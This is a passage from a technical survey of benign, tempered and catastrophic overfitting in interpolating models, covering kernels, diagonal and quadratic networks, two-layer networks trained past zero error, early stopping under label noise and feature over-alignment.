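To see how often this happens, note that the gaps between n random inputs are nearly independent. Each is shorter than u/n with probability of about u, when u is small. A tall spike needs both outer gaps to be short, so a spike taller than h has a probability of about 1/h², leaving out constants. The density of spike heights is then 2/h³, and spikes taller than 1 contribute

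∫₁^∞ h^s · (2/h³) dh = 2/(2 − s)

to the average of |error|^s if s is below 2. At s = 2, the integral diverges. The table splits it up by height.

| Spike height | Share of spikes | Contribution to absolute error | Contribution to squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 99% | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.0099% | 0.018 | 4.6 |

Spikes that are ten times taller are 100 times rarer, but their squared errors are 100 times larger, so each tenfold range of heights contributes equally to the squared error. With n gaps, the tallest spike is about √n high. The squared error should therefore grow only like ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million would roughly double it. Such slow growth would be hard to recognise as catastrophic in most experiments.

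The divergence depends on the spacing of the inputs as well as on label noise. When the inputs form an evenly spaced grid, a spike can at most double the height of the curve, and Joshi and colleagues proved that overfitting is then tempered for every s. Some simplified analyses of interpolation use such a grid, which for this network removes the divergence.

The regime also depends on whether one averages the error over training sets or considers a single one. At each end of the interval, the network extends the line through the two training points nearest that end, which is extremely steep if they are close together. The expected error over all training sets is therefore infinite, even for absolute error (s = 1). Mallinar and colleagues define the regimes by this expectation, so the network is catastrophic in absolute error too under their definition. But as n grows, the probability that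 a single training set gives a bounded absolute error approaches 1, and this description seems more useful to someone who trains one network.

The Sobolev theorem does not cover this case. The network's norm is essentially the total amount of bending, which corresponds to order 2 and exponent 1, but in one dimension the theorem requires an order below 1.5. It is also uncertain how closely gradient descent follows the smallest-norm solution in regression, although Joshi and colleagues point to similar spikes in earlier gradient descent experiments.

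### Networks chosen by size or at random

Overfitting can be tempered without gradient descent. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* for two other ways of choosing an exact fit. One takes the network with the fewest weights, and the other draws a network at random from all those that fit. The weights and unit outputs are 0 or 1, and the inputs are strings of d bits. A small "teacher" network generates the labels, and noise flips a share q of them.

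If labels are flipped at rate q, independently of the inputs, the error on noisy test labels tends to 2q(1 − q), as it does for one-nearest-neighbour. This corresponds to an error of q on clean labels, which matches the noise profiles of image classifiers. If the flips can depend on the inputs, the error is at most about 1 − 2^(−H(q)), where H(q) is the entropy of a single flip in bits. For q = 10%, the limit is 18% and the bound is about 28%.

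A counting argument explains the second one. A network can fit the training data by copying the teacher and recording which labels are wrong. The record takes about n·H(q) bits, the same amount of noise that Nikolaou calculates for every interpolator. Harel and colleagues construct a network that stores it in about that many one-bit weights, so the smallest exact fit is one of roughly 2^(nH(q)) networks. A given network with test error e fits n random examples with probability (1 − e)^n. The expected number of small networks with that error that fit the data is therefore at most about

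2^(nH(q)) · (1 − e)^n,

which goes to zero if e is above 1 − 2^(−H(q)).

Random networks can be much larger, but they behave similarly because their extra units are easy to switch off. Once a unit is off, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. Many large networks therefore compute the same function as the small exact fit, so a randomly drawn network is likely to predict about as well.

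These theorems need networks with at least 16 layers, and for random networks the width must exceed about n^(3/4). With 50,000 examples, that is about 3,300 units per layer, ignoring logarithms. The input dimension d must also grow with the data, since n has to grow faster than d² log d but more slowly than 2^(d/2). If d were fixed, there would be only 2^d possible inputs, and identical inputs with conflicting labels would eventually make an exact fit impossible. The theorems still cover cases where n is far larger than d. For d = 100, n can range from about 66,000 to about 10^15, ignoring constants.

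*Deep lifts* extends the random draw to ReLU networks with continuous weights and lets an adversary choose which labels to corrupt. Suppose that a network of width w can compute the true function, that the random network has width m and D layers, and that k training labels are wrong. The probability that the random network's prediction at a new input is off by more than a small tolerance is at most about

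m(wD + k)/n,

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the depth of the small network. If the wrong labels dominate, this is the width times the corrupted share.

Because this is a bound on a probability, it is informative only when it is below 1. With 10,000 examples, 100 wrong labels, w = 5 and D = 10, the bound is 0.3 for a random network of width 20 but 15 for one of width 1,000. At width 1,000, the bound is informative only if the share of wrong labels is well below 0.1%. More data does not help if that share stays the same, because the bound eventually grows like log n.

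The proof starts from a network that computes the true function and adds a narrow bump at each mislabeled training point. Such a network would predict well almost everywhere, so good exact fits exist even in low dimension. However, choosing an exact fit at random or by smallest norm does not reliably give a good one.

### Too local or not local enough

An interpolator can give too much or too little weight to the training points nearest a new input. The singular-kernel smoother, which weights each training label by 1/distance^a, is benign only when a equals the input dimension d. It gives the nearest points too much weight when a > d and too little when a < d. Barzilai and colleagues worked out how large the error is in both cases.

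If a is above d, the j nearest neighbours effectively determine each prediction, where j depends on a/d but not on n. The prediction can be wrong only if at least one of their labels is wrong, so the error is at most about jq. It is wrong whenever all j labels are, so the error is at least about q^j.

If a is below d, distant examples can together outweigh all the nearby ones. In one of Barzilai and colleagues' experiments, 10% of the inputs lay between 0 and 1/4 and had the correct label −1, while the other 90% lay between 3/4 and 1 and had the correct label +1. For a new input at 1/8, with a = 1/2, the nearby group has a total weight of about 0.57n and the distant group about 1.04n. The method therefore predicts +1, although the correct label is −1. Label noise multiplies each group's weighted sum of labels by 1 − 2q, so it does not change which group has the larger effect.

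At a = 1, the nearby group's weight grows like n ln n while the distant group's grows like n, so the nearby group eventually outweighs the distant one. In the experiments with 2,000 examples, when a was below 1, the error quickly reached 10%, the size of the smaller group, at every noise level. When a was above 1, the error rose gradually and depended on the noise.

The relevant dimension is that of the surface on which the data lie. For inputs on a sphere in three-dimensional space, whose surface is two-dimensional, the best exponent was 2. If this dimension is unknown, Barzilai and colleagues recommend overestimating it, because an exponent that is too large does less harm than one that is too small.

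### Adding spikes to a kernel or an activation function

To be benign in a fixed dimension, an exact fit has to average over many neighbours almost everywhere and still pass through every label. *Mind the spikes* achieves this in kernel regression by adding an ordinary smooth kernel to ρ times a kernel so narrow that it is almost zero between any two training inputs.

The combined kernel's matrix on the training inputs is approximately K + ρI, where K is the smooth kernel's matrix on those inputs and I is the identity matrix. The narrow kernel therefore acts as a ridge penalty of ρ, as the low-variance tail does in linear regression. It also adds a spike at each training input so that the predictor fits the label there.

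*Mind the spikes* proves that the excess risk goes to zero if ρ shrinks slowly enough and the narrow kernel's width shrinks slightly faster than n^(−2/d). Typical neighbours are n^(−1/d) apart, but because there are about n²/2 pairs of inputs, the closest pair is only about n^(−2/d) apart. For 10,000 inputs in a unit square, the two distances are 0.01 and 0.0001. Spikes this narrow cover at most about n · n^(−2) = 1/n of the space.

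This does not contradict the Sobolev theorem. The fit minimises a norm that changes with n, and narrow spikes add less to that norm as the data grow. In a fixed Sobolev norm from the theorem's range, the fit's factor A grows without limit, and the lower bound on its error goes to zero.

With a suitable ρ, the error also shrinks at the best possible rate for smooth targets, up to logarithmic factors. A well-tuned ridge penalty achieves the best rate as well, so statistically, fitting the noise here neither helps nor does significant harm.

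Since the activation function determines the kernel of a lazy network, a suitable activation function can produce the spikes. *Mind the spikes* adds a small, fast ripple to the ReLU, giving

ReLU(z) + 0.014 sin(100z + π/4).

At a training input, the ripples of many hidden units reinforce one another and form a spike, while between training inputs they nearly cancel.

In an experiment with 15 noisy examples on a circle and networks of 20,000 hidden units, the ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully. The network with the ripple also fitted every label, but its test error was nearly optimal. Removing the ripple after training left a smooth function close to the true one, so the network had separated the signal from the memorised noise.

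Fifteen examples cannot demonstrate a limit, and other choices of amplitude and frequency did worse. The network was also deliberately kept close to lazy training. It is still unknown whether an activation function can have the same effect in a network that learns features.

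## What changes when a network learns its own features?

Feature learning changes which norm the network minimises. A lazily trained network finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm in a fixed set of features. In two small models that theorists can solve, networks that adapt their features and have a small penalty on the weights minimise a different norm, which favours functions built from few features. This helps them find structure in the target but makes them worse at spreading label noise thinly. The error still peaks at the interpolation threshold.

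### From a penalty on weights to a norm on functions

A diagonal linear network multiplies each input coordinate by two trainable weights, so f(x) = Σ aᵢbᵢxᵢ. It computes the same functions as linear regression with coefficients θᵢ = aᵢbᵢ. Weight decay adds (λ/2) Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) to the training loss, and the cheapest way to build a coefficient θᵢ follows in three lines:

1. (|aᵢ| − |bᵢ|)² ≥ 0.
2. Therefore aᵢ² + bᵢ² ≥ 2|aᵢbᵢ| = 2|θᵢ|.
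3. The two sides are equal when |aᵢ| = |bᵢ| = √|θᵢ|.

At its minimum, the penalty is therefore λ Σ|θᵢ|, so a squared penalty on the weights becomes a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients, as in the LASSO. For example, the network can build a coefficient of 4 from weights of 4 and 1, whose squares add up to 17, or from two weights of 2, whose squares add up to 8.

As λ goes to zero, the network converges to the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, just as ridge regression converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. The two fits can be very different. In the earlier example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, the network converges to (0, 2.5), which uses only one coordinate, while ridge regression converges to (1, 2).

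Gradient descent can also favour such a norm without an explicit penalty. When it trains a diagonal network this way, the size of the starting weights determines how strongly the fit favours sparse coefficients. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, matched each starting size to a norm between the sum of absolute values and the Euclidean norm. In their experiments, the size of the network's coefficients grew with n much as it does for the matching minimum-norm fit.

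The second model has one hidden layer of m units with squared activations, whose outputs the network adds together. Up to a constant factor, it computes

f(x) = Σₖ ((wₖ·x)² − ‖wₖ‖²) = xᵀMx − tr(M), where M = Σₖ wₖwₖᵀ.

Subtracting ‖wₖ‖² makes the average output zero for standard Gaussian inputs. The weight penalty Σₖ‖wₖ‖² is exactly the trace of M. M has no negative eigenvalues, so its trace is also its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Penalising the nuclear norm favours low-rank matrices, just as penalising the sum of absolute values favours coefficients that are mostly zero. Five hidden units could produce any M of rank 5, so weight decay steers a wide network towards functions that a narrow one could compute.

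The quadratic network and a kernel method are both linear in the products xᵢxⱼ, but they penalise M differently. Kernel ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared entries of M, while the network penalises the nuclear norm. For a matrix with one eigenvalue of 10 and a matrix with a hundred eigenvalues of 1, the sum of squares is 100, so the kernel method penalises them equally. The nuclear norm is 10 for the first and 100 for the second, so the network penalises the second more.

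### The Nuclear Route

Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) calculated the exact test error of quadratic networks in high dimensions in *The Nuclear Route*. The inputs are standard Gaussian. The labels are the outputs of a "teacher" network of the same type, with m* hidden units, plus Gaussian noise. The trained network has at least as many hidden units as input dimensions (m ≥ d). As d grows, m and m* grow in proportion to it. The number of training examples, n, grows in proportion to d² because M has about d²/2 free entries.

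Their main theorem gives the training loss, the test error and the singular values of the weights at every global minimum of the penalised loss, for any positive penalty. Two equations in two unknowns determine all of these. In effect, training adds a random symmetric matrix to the teacher's matrix, subtracts a threshold from every eigenvalue of the result, and sets any that are then negative to zero. The first unknown is the size of the random matrix, and the second determines the threshold.

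To prove this, Erba and colleagues rewrite the loss in terms of M, which makes it convex. They then replace the matrices xxᵀ − I with Gaussian random matrices, which leaves the limiting errors unchanged, and analyse approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that converges to the minimum. Earlier work had shown that every local minimum of the loss is global when m ≥ d. The theorem therefore describes any minimum that gradient descent reaches. In simulations with d = 300, the test errors matched the formula closely.

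The interpolation threshold is the sample size at which only one matrix M still fits all the labels. Beyond it, noisy labels have no exact fit. Counting free entries would put it at n = d²/2, but it's usually lower:

- If the noise is vanishingly small and the teacher has m* = κd units, with κ below 1, the threshold is n/d² = (1 + 2κ − κ²)/4.
- If the noise is vanishingly small and κ is at least 1, it is 1/2.
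- As the noise grows without limit, it falls to 1/4.

For d = 1,000 and a teacher with 200 units, the threshold is about 340,000 examples with almost no noise and 250,000 when the noise is much larger than the signal. The network can only add squares, so it can fit only half as many purely random labels as an unconstrained symmetric matrix could. Labels that mostly follow a teacher of the same type are easier to fit. In linear regression, the threshold is n = d whatever the labels are.

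With noisy labels, the test error forms a cusp at the threshold as the penalty goes to zero. This is the double-descent peak, and tuning the penalty removes it. For a fixed noise level and a teacher whose width is proportional to d, the equations give a peak of finite height, unlike the infinite peak in linear regression. The difference arises because the eigenvalues cannot be negative. This constraint keeps the set of exact fits bounded once n exceeds d²/4, and with finite noise the threshold lies above d²/4. For very narrow teachers, the threshold approaches d²/4, and the constraint no longer guarantees a finite peak.

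Without label noise, and when m* is much smaller than d, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm recovers the teacher exactly from about 3m*d examples. For d = 1,000 and ten teacher units, that is 30,000 examples, even though many other exact fits exist until n reaches about 255,000. According to the Euclidean formula, a kernel method on the same quadratic features would miss about 94% of the signal at 30,000 examples.

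### Why extra width does not help

Once the width m reaches d, the global minima no longer depend on m, provided that the penalty is scaled in proportion to 1/√m. In the limit of a vanishing penalty, this scaling is unnecessary. With d = 1,000, a network of 1,000 units has a million weights and one of 100,000 units has a hundred million, but both reach the peak at the same number of examples, with the same test error.

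Widening such a network therefore doesn't move it past the peak, though more data or a better penalty can. Random-feature models and lazily trained networks do move past the peak once they are wide enough.

I doubt this carries over to ordinary deep networks, because it depends on the squared activation. M is a d × d matrix, so d units can already produce every M that a wider network can. A ReLU network, however, can compute new functions each time it gains a unit, and the test error of Nakkiran and colleagues' ResNets did fall again after its peak as the networks widened. The quadratic network still shows that adding parameters helps only if it changes which exact fit has the smallest norm.

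Networks narrower than d can reach the same minima if they have at least as many units as the rank of the solution. With fewer units, the limit on rank makes the problem non-convex, and the theorem no longer applies.

### A phase diagram for both models

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to other sample sizes and penalties, and to diagonal networks. It assumes that the target has a few strong components and many weak ones. In the quadratic network, the teacher's i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−β), and in the diagonal network, its i-th coefficient is typically of that size. Both use β > 1/2.

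The two models follow nearly the same laws in terms of an effective sample size N, which is n for diagonal networks and n/d for quadratic ones. With noisy labels and a small enough penalty, the excess risk goes through four stages as N grows:

1. When N is of order 1, the network has learned almost nothing.
2. The risk then falls like N^(−1+1/(2β)) as the network picks up weaker and weaker components.
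3. The cost of fitted noise overtakes this gain and the risk rises to a peak near N = d, where it is of order λ^(−2/3).
4. Beyond the peak, the network can no longer fit the noise exactly, and the risk falls like d/N.

For quadratic networks the cost of fitted noise is of order (N/d)^(2/5). Setting this equal to N^(−1+1/(2β)) shows where the harmful stage begins:

N ≈ d^(4β/(14β−5)).

For d = 1,000 and β = 1, the exponent is 4/9 and N is about 21.5, or n = 21,500 training examples. The peak is near N = 1,000, or a million examples. Between those two sample sizes, collecting more data makes the network worse. The table follows this example with λ = 0.001 and ignores all constant factors, so only the pattern is meaningful.

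| Training examples | Target not yet learned | Fitted noise | Excess risk, tiny penalty | Excess risk, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 21,500 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 100 | 0.03 |
| 10,000,000 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The harmful stage starts earlier for simpler targets, because the network finishes learning them sooner and then has only noise left to fit. As β increases, the onset falls towards about 7,200 examples for d = 1,000.

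During the harmful stage, a few large eigenvalues of the learned matrix stand apart from the rest and correspond to components of the target. The others form a continuous group near zero, which is fitted noise. The number of large eigenvalues is about (4n/(σ²d))^(1/(2β)), so with σ² = 1 the network in the example has learned about nine components at 21,500 examples and twenty at 100,000. It has learned more of the target's components at the larger sample size but predicts worse, because the fitted noise has grown faster.

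A well-chosen penalty raises the threshold just enough to remove the noise group, though it also shrinks the large eigenvalues a little. In the range where overfitting would otherwise do harm, the best λ is of order √(N/d). It achieves the best rate of any method, up to logarithmic factors for diagonal networks. Too strong a penalty removes the signal as well. With λ = √d, or about 32 in the example, every eigenvalue stays at zero until there are around a million training examples.

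The power 2/5 comes from the shape of the noise eigenvalue distribution. Let a be n/d² and δ be the size of the random matrix in Erba and colleagues' description. The matrix's eigenvalues follow a semicircle distribution, whose density near the edge grows as the square root of the distance from the edge. If the threshold keeps only the eigenvalues within a small fraction x of the edge, the share kept is of order x^(3/2) and their average square over all d directions is of order δ²x^(7/2). For small a, the two equations give x^(5/2) of order a and δ² of order σ²/a, so the excess risk from noise is of order (σ²/a) · a^(7/5) = σ²a^(2/5).

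### Matching the phases to the three regimes

The regime depends on how n grows relative to d, as it does in the linear theory. For quadratic networks with a vanishing penalty:

| How the training set grows | Excess risk | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| n/d → ∞ and n/d² → 0 | Goes to zero | Benign |
| n/d² fixed, below the threshold | Stays positive | Tempered |
| n/d² at the threshold | Order λ^(−2/3), diverges as λ → 0 | Catastrophic |
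| n/d² → ∞ | Order d²/n, goes to zero | No exact fit |

For diagonal networks, n/d takes the place of n/d², and the first row only requires that n grows while n/d goes to zero.

The stage that Defilippis and colleagues call harmful overfitting is partly benign under these definitions. If n grows like d^1.5, for example, the error due to noise eventually dominates the excess risk, but it still shrinks like d^(−1/5). This is so slow that even at d = 1,000,000 the error would be about 6% of σ², ignoring constants. "Benign" here means only that the excess risk tends to zero, and a tuned penalty would do much better at any realistic size.

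The catastrophic row also applies only when the target's strength is concentrated in a few components. With the wide teachers of Erba and colleagues, the peak stays finite and overfitting at the threshold is tempered.

The phase diagram is less firmly established than the theorem behind it. The theorem holds when N/d and λ stay fixed as d grows, which covers only a narrow part of the diagram. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the same equations remain accurate elsewhere, and they derive their rates from that conjecture. The predictions agreed well with trained networks for d between 100 and 800 and three choices of penalty. It is also encouraging that theorists extended similar formulas for ridge regression in the same way and later proved the extension correct. Still, the exponent 4β/(14β − 5) is an unproved prediction supported by simulation.

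### The price of seeking sparsity

For diagonal networks, the error from fitting noise in the phase diagram is of order 1/ln(d/n), which falls much more slowly than a power of n/d. This rate has independent support because it matches the excess risk of about σ²/ln(d/n) for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and sparse targets. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021) first proved that result in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data*.

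A short calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the labels are pure noise. To fit them cheaply, the network uses the input coordinates that happen to correlate best with the noise. More coordinates offer better accidental matches, but the best of d random correlations improves only like the square root of a logarithm. The smallest possible sum of absolute coefficients is therefore about σ√(n/(2 ln(d/n))). This fit has at most n nonzero coefficients, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its squared length is at least

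(1/n) · σ²n/(2 ln(d/n)) = σ²/(2 ln(d/n)),

which is half the exact value. The Euclidean fit can instead spread the same noise over all d coefficients.

With n = 400 and d = 20,000, the excess risk σ²/ln(d/n) is 0.26σ². Increasing d to two million reduces it only to 0.12σ². The same increase would reduce the Euclidean fit's noise term from about 0.02σ² to 0.0002σ², but that fit would lose at least 98% of the signal at either value of d.

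A norm between these two can do better than either. Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, studied the exact fit that minimises Σ|θᵢ|^s for s between 1 and 2, with a target that uses a single coordinate. For fixed s and σ, and within a certain range of dimensions, the excess risk is of order

d^(2s−2)/n^s + n/d.

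The first term is the error in learning the target, and the second is the error from noise, which no exact fit can avoid. If d = n², the first term is n^(3s−4). It shrinks like n^(−0.7) for s = 1.1 and n^(−0.4) for s = 1.2, but does not shrink for s = 4/3. The first two rates are both faster than the 1/ln n rate of the sparsest norm.

These rates omit a constant that matters when s is close to 1. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in a companion to Kur and Pathak's paper, show that the noise term grows exponentially in 1/(s − 1). Moving s towards 1 improves the fit to the target but increases the error from noise, so the best s depends on the sample size.

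Donhauser and colleagues saw the same trade-off in experiments. With 100 examples and 5,000 coordinates, the best s was 1 without noise and an intermediate value with noise. In a data set of 72 leukaemia patients and 7,070 measurements, the best s also moved away from 1 when they flipped some labels. For noisy data in practice, they would recommend a regularised method over any interpolator.

### Does the result survive without Gaussian inputs?

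For s above 1, it largely does. Adamczak and colleagues derived sufficient conditions for benign overfitting for every finite s above 1. They made several assumptions about the inputs but didn't require them to be Gaussian, and they allowed targets with more than one nonzero coefficient. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* obtained similar conditions for independent input coordinates without heavy tails, including when the norm is the largest absolute coefficient. This case matters in practice because optimisers such as Adam select it in some settings.

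At s = 1, the same paper gives a counterexample. Its input coordinates are each plus or minus a constant, and d is greater than 2n·2^n. With so many coordinates, every possible pattern of signs across the training set is likely to appear. The smallest norm that can fit a set of residuals then depends only on the largest residual, so a single extreme noise value can determine the fitted signal. For a suitable noise distribution, with probability at least 1/5, the excess risk is at least σ²ln(n)/9, which grows with n.

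The counterexample is more of a concern for the theory than for real data, because it needs over 40 million coordinates for only 20 examples. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with 400 examples and far fewer coordinates, inputs of ±1 followed the Gaussian formula closely.

### How far these models are from deep ReLU networks

The first step carries over to two-layer ReLU networks. Doubling the incoming weights w of a ReLU unit and halving its output weight a leaves the function unchanged, so the three-line argument applies again. Rescaling each unit to minimise its penalty gives λ|a|‖w‖, and as λ goes to zero, the penalty selects the exact fit with the smallest sum of |a|‖w‖ over all units. Joshi and colleagues analysed a norm of this kind for one-dimensional inputs and found that overfitting was tempered or catastrophic depending on the loss. No comparable formula exists for the test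 error of the minimum-norm fit in high dimensions.

Depth makes the problem harder. In a diagonal network with three layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce θᵢ is proportional to |θᵢ|^(2/3). This penalty favours sparse coefficients even more strongly, but it isn't convex, so training may stop far from the global minimum. Both the Nuclear Route and the phase diagram describe only global minima.

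The two models also leave out most of what makes image classification difficult. A diagonal network is linear, a quadratic one treats any higher-order pattern as noise, and the Gaussian inputs have no structure of their own. Zhang and Louis point out that, in practice, researchers rarely know which norm, if any, the training of a deep network minimises.

An experiment by Donhauser and colleagues suggests that the trade-off between structure and noise may extend further. They classified MNIST digits from 500 training images with the kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks. With clean labels, test error rose steadily with depth, which they interpret as a weakening preference for simple image structure. With noisy labels, an intermediate depth gave the lowest test error. But these kernels are fixed before training, so the experiment varies the strength of a built-in preference and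 doesn't test a network that learns its features.

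## What happens when training continues to zero error and beyond?

With noisy labels, training a network to zero error can destroy features it learned earlier. The clearest case is a two-layer network whose entire training theorists can analyze. It learns the structure in the data quickly, then loses it much later while fitting the noise. Large deep networks often avoid this decline, and on some tasks test error falls long after training error reaches zero.

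### Three periods of training

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied the network

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

where each first-layer vector wⱼ has length 1 and gradient flow trains both layers on squared error. The inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels are y = g(u·x) + ε, so they depend on a single hidden direction u. The number of examples n grows in proportion to the number of first-layer weights, md.

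All the second-layer weights aⱼ start at the same value, which does not depend on the width. In this scaling, lazy training would need them to start at about √m. For wide networks, training then passes through three periods:

| Time | Second-layer weights | Overlap of wⱼ with u | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Becomes large | Falls | Falls equally |
| Between 1 and m | Grow, but stay far below √m | Stays large | Falls slowly | Roughly constant |
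| Order m and later | Reach order √m | Falls to order 1/√m | Goes to zero | Rises to the level of a fixed kernel |

In the early period, the hidden units behave alike, so the shared second-layer weight a and the overlap v = wⱼ·u describe the whole network. If the target g equals the activation φ, a single unit that points along u computes the target. In that case, a and v both go to 1, and the test error reaches the Bayes risk.

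The network does not stay there. A small correction to *a* grows in proportion to *t*/*m* and becomes important once *t* is comparable to *m*. By then the network has started to fit the noise. It then loses the hidden direction, a process Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

### Why fitting noise needs large second-layer weights

The long delay arises because a wide network with small second-layer weights cannot fit noise. Each hidden unit can correlate only weakly with the noise in the training labels. If the unit is linear, the average of εᵢ(w·xᵢ) over the training set is w·(Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ)/n. The sum Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ has a length of about σ√(nd), so even the best w gives a correlation of only about σ√(d/n). An activation function with bounded slope changes this by at most a constant factor C.

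The network's output is an average of its units, weighted by the aⱼ, so its correlation with the noise is at most Cσ√(d/n) times the average of |aⱼ|. If the labels are pure noise and the network fits them exactly, this correlation must equal the average of εᵢ², which is σ². Therefore

average |aⱼ| ≥ (σ/C)√(n/d).

Since n is proportional to md, the right-hand side grows like √m. With n = 0.3md and C = 1, the weights must average at least 5.5σ at a width of 100 and 55σ at a width of 10,000.

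A similar argument gives an upper bound on the gap between training and test error while the weights are small. At a fixed ratio of examples to weights, wider networks therefore start to overfit later.

Montanari and Urbani also calculated what happens if the second-layer weights are frozen at some multiple of √m. If the multiple is below a sharp threshold, gradient flow stalls at a positive training error, and above it the training error goes to zero. When the second-layer weights are free to change, they grow slowly towards this threshold while the rest of the network adjusts quickly. At each moment, the training error is close to the value it would reach if the second-layer weights were frozen at their current size.

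### An exact fit with a kernel's error

Once the network has fitted the noise, its test error is the same as that of a kernel chosen before training. Here n is much larger than d but much smaller than d², so such a kernel learns only the linear part of the target, as the results on kernels in high dimension would suggest.

In one of Montanari and Urbani's examples, the signal has a variance of 1.07, with 0.90 of it from the linear part, and the noise has a variance of 0.09. Early in training, the test error falls to 0.09. Their formula for networks with large second-layer weights implies a final error between 0.26 and 0.30, roughly three times as high. Most of the increase comes from forgetting the nonlinear part of the signal, which adds 0.17, while fitting the noise adds at most 0.04.

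The final fit is therefore tempered, although the same network had almost no excess risk earlier in training. A network can leave the lazy regime, learn the right features and still end up with a kernel method's error when it interpolates.

Large weight movements are not evidence of useful features either. If the second-layer weights start at order √m, the network learns the best linear approximation to the target almost immediately. Its first-layer weights then move a long way, but at right angles to u, so the network learns nothing more about the target from this movement.

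Much of this account is a calculation rather than a proof. Montanari and Urbani treat each training example's error as a random function of the weights and replace it with a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. They then use dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics, to derive equations for the training curves when n and d are large. In simulations with d = 200, real two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent closely followed the predicted curves.

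Two results are rigorous and do not need the Gaussian replacement. The gap between test and training error stays small while the training time t is much less than m^(1/4), where m is the width, and the two-number description of the early period is accurate up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). For a width of 10,000, m^(1/4) is only 10, while according to the calculation, overfitting starts at a time of order 10,000. No one has yet proved that the network unlearns its features.

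### When does stopping early help?

If a network behaves like this one, the best time to stop is at the end of the early period. For kernel methods, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found an exact condition for whether stopping early helps. They used the rules-and-facts task, in which a share ρ of the training labels is random and the others follow the sign of w*·x. When n and d grow in proportion, the kernel matrix effectively becomes

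A·XXᵀ/d + B·I,

where A is the strength of the kernel's linear part and B is the combined strength of its higher-order parts. The linear part learns the rule, and the identity matrix provides the capacity to fit random labels. As in ridge regression, B/A is the kernel's built-in penalty.

Stopping early reduces the test error if and only if

B/A < π/(2(1 − ρ)²) − 1.

The right-hand side is the ideal ridge penalty for this task. If w*·x has variance 1, the best linear prediction of a label from it has slope (1 − ρ)√(2/π). This prediction explains a share 2(1 − ρ)²/π of the labels' variance, and the rest acts as noise. The right-hand side equals the ratio of noise to signal, which is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 5.3 when half of them are.

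A kernel whose built-in penalty is too small therefore needs early stopping to make up the difference. If the penalty is too large, the error keeps falling until the fit is exact, but a different kernel would do better. When the two sides are equal, the exact fit has the lowest error that any kernel in this family reaches at any point in training, which is a stronger result than benign overfitting.

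The condition for early stopping to help does not depend on the ratio of n to d, but the size of the benefit does, and it can be small. For a kernel with a built-in penalty of 1.9, stopping early starts to help when more than 26% of the labels are random. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's map of the gains beyond that point, the marked levels are only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. When the built-in penalty is too small, a tuned ridge penalty does slightly better than the best stopping time.

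Their results with deep networks look different from Montanari and Urbani's three periods. They trained networks to separate 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs in CIFAR-10 and added 1,400 automobiles with random labels. Small or shallow networks, and models with fixed features, became worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles. In larger, deeper convolutional networks this decline almost disappeared, and test error was lowest after the networks had fitted every random label.

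The automobiles may be an easy case, because a network that can recognise them can store their labels without changing its answers for cats and dogs, as Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture would predict. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report the same qualitative pattern in a more demanding control, where some of the cats and dogs were given the random labels instead.

That result is hard to reconcile with Mallinar and colleagues' finding that early stopping made image networks look nearly benign. The tasks and architectures differed, and the longer runs may have continued past the temporary rise in test error known as epoch-wise double descent. Neither experiment shows that early stopping is always useful or always unnecessary. The kernel result shows that an exact fit can be the best point in training, but not how a deep network would learn a representation for which this is true.

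### How strongly should a network learn features?

In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) found that learning features as strongly as possible harms test accuracy, as unlearning them does. They multiplied a network's output by a constant c and divided the learning rate by c. With a small c, the weights have to change more before the output can fit the labels, so feature learning is stronger.

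They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until training accuracy exceeded 99%. An intermediate c worked best for every architecture. In one CIFAR-100 comparison, test accuracy was 59.76% with c = 1/16 and 53.57% with the usual c = 1, even with the learning rate tuned for each. Reducing c further lowered accuracy.

Their explanation uses a two-layer ReLU network and two Gaussian clusters. Very small starting weights have a similar effect to a small c. Before the loss falls much, the hidden units turn almost exactly towards the average training example of one class. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment, because the average of a finite sample is not the true centre of the class. Larger starting weights constrain the direction less, which avoids this error but worsens ordinary overfitting.

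Suppose the centre of a class has length 1, and each of its 100 training examples has independent noise with standard deviation 0.05 in each of 4,000 dimensions. The noise in their average has length 0.05 × √(4,000/100) ≈ 0.32, so the average points about 18 degrees away from the true centre. As the amount of data grows, this angle shrinks towards zero, and the strongest feature learning becomes best.

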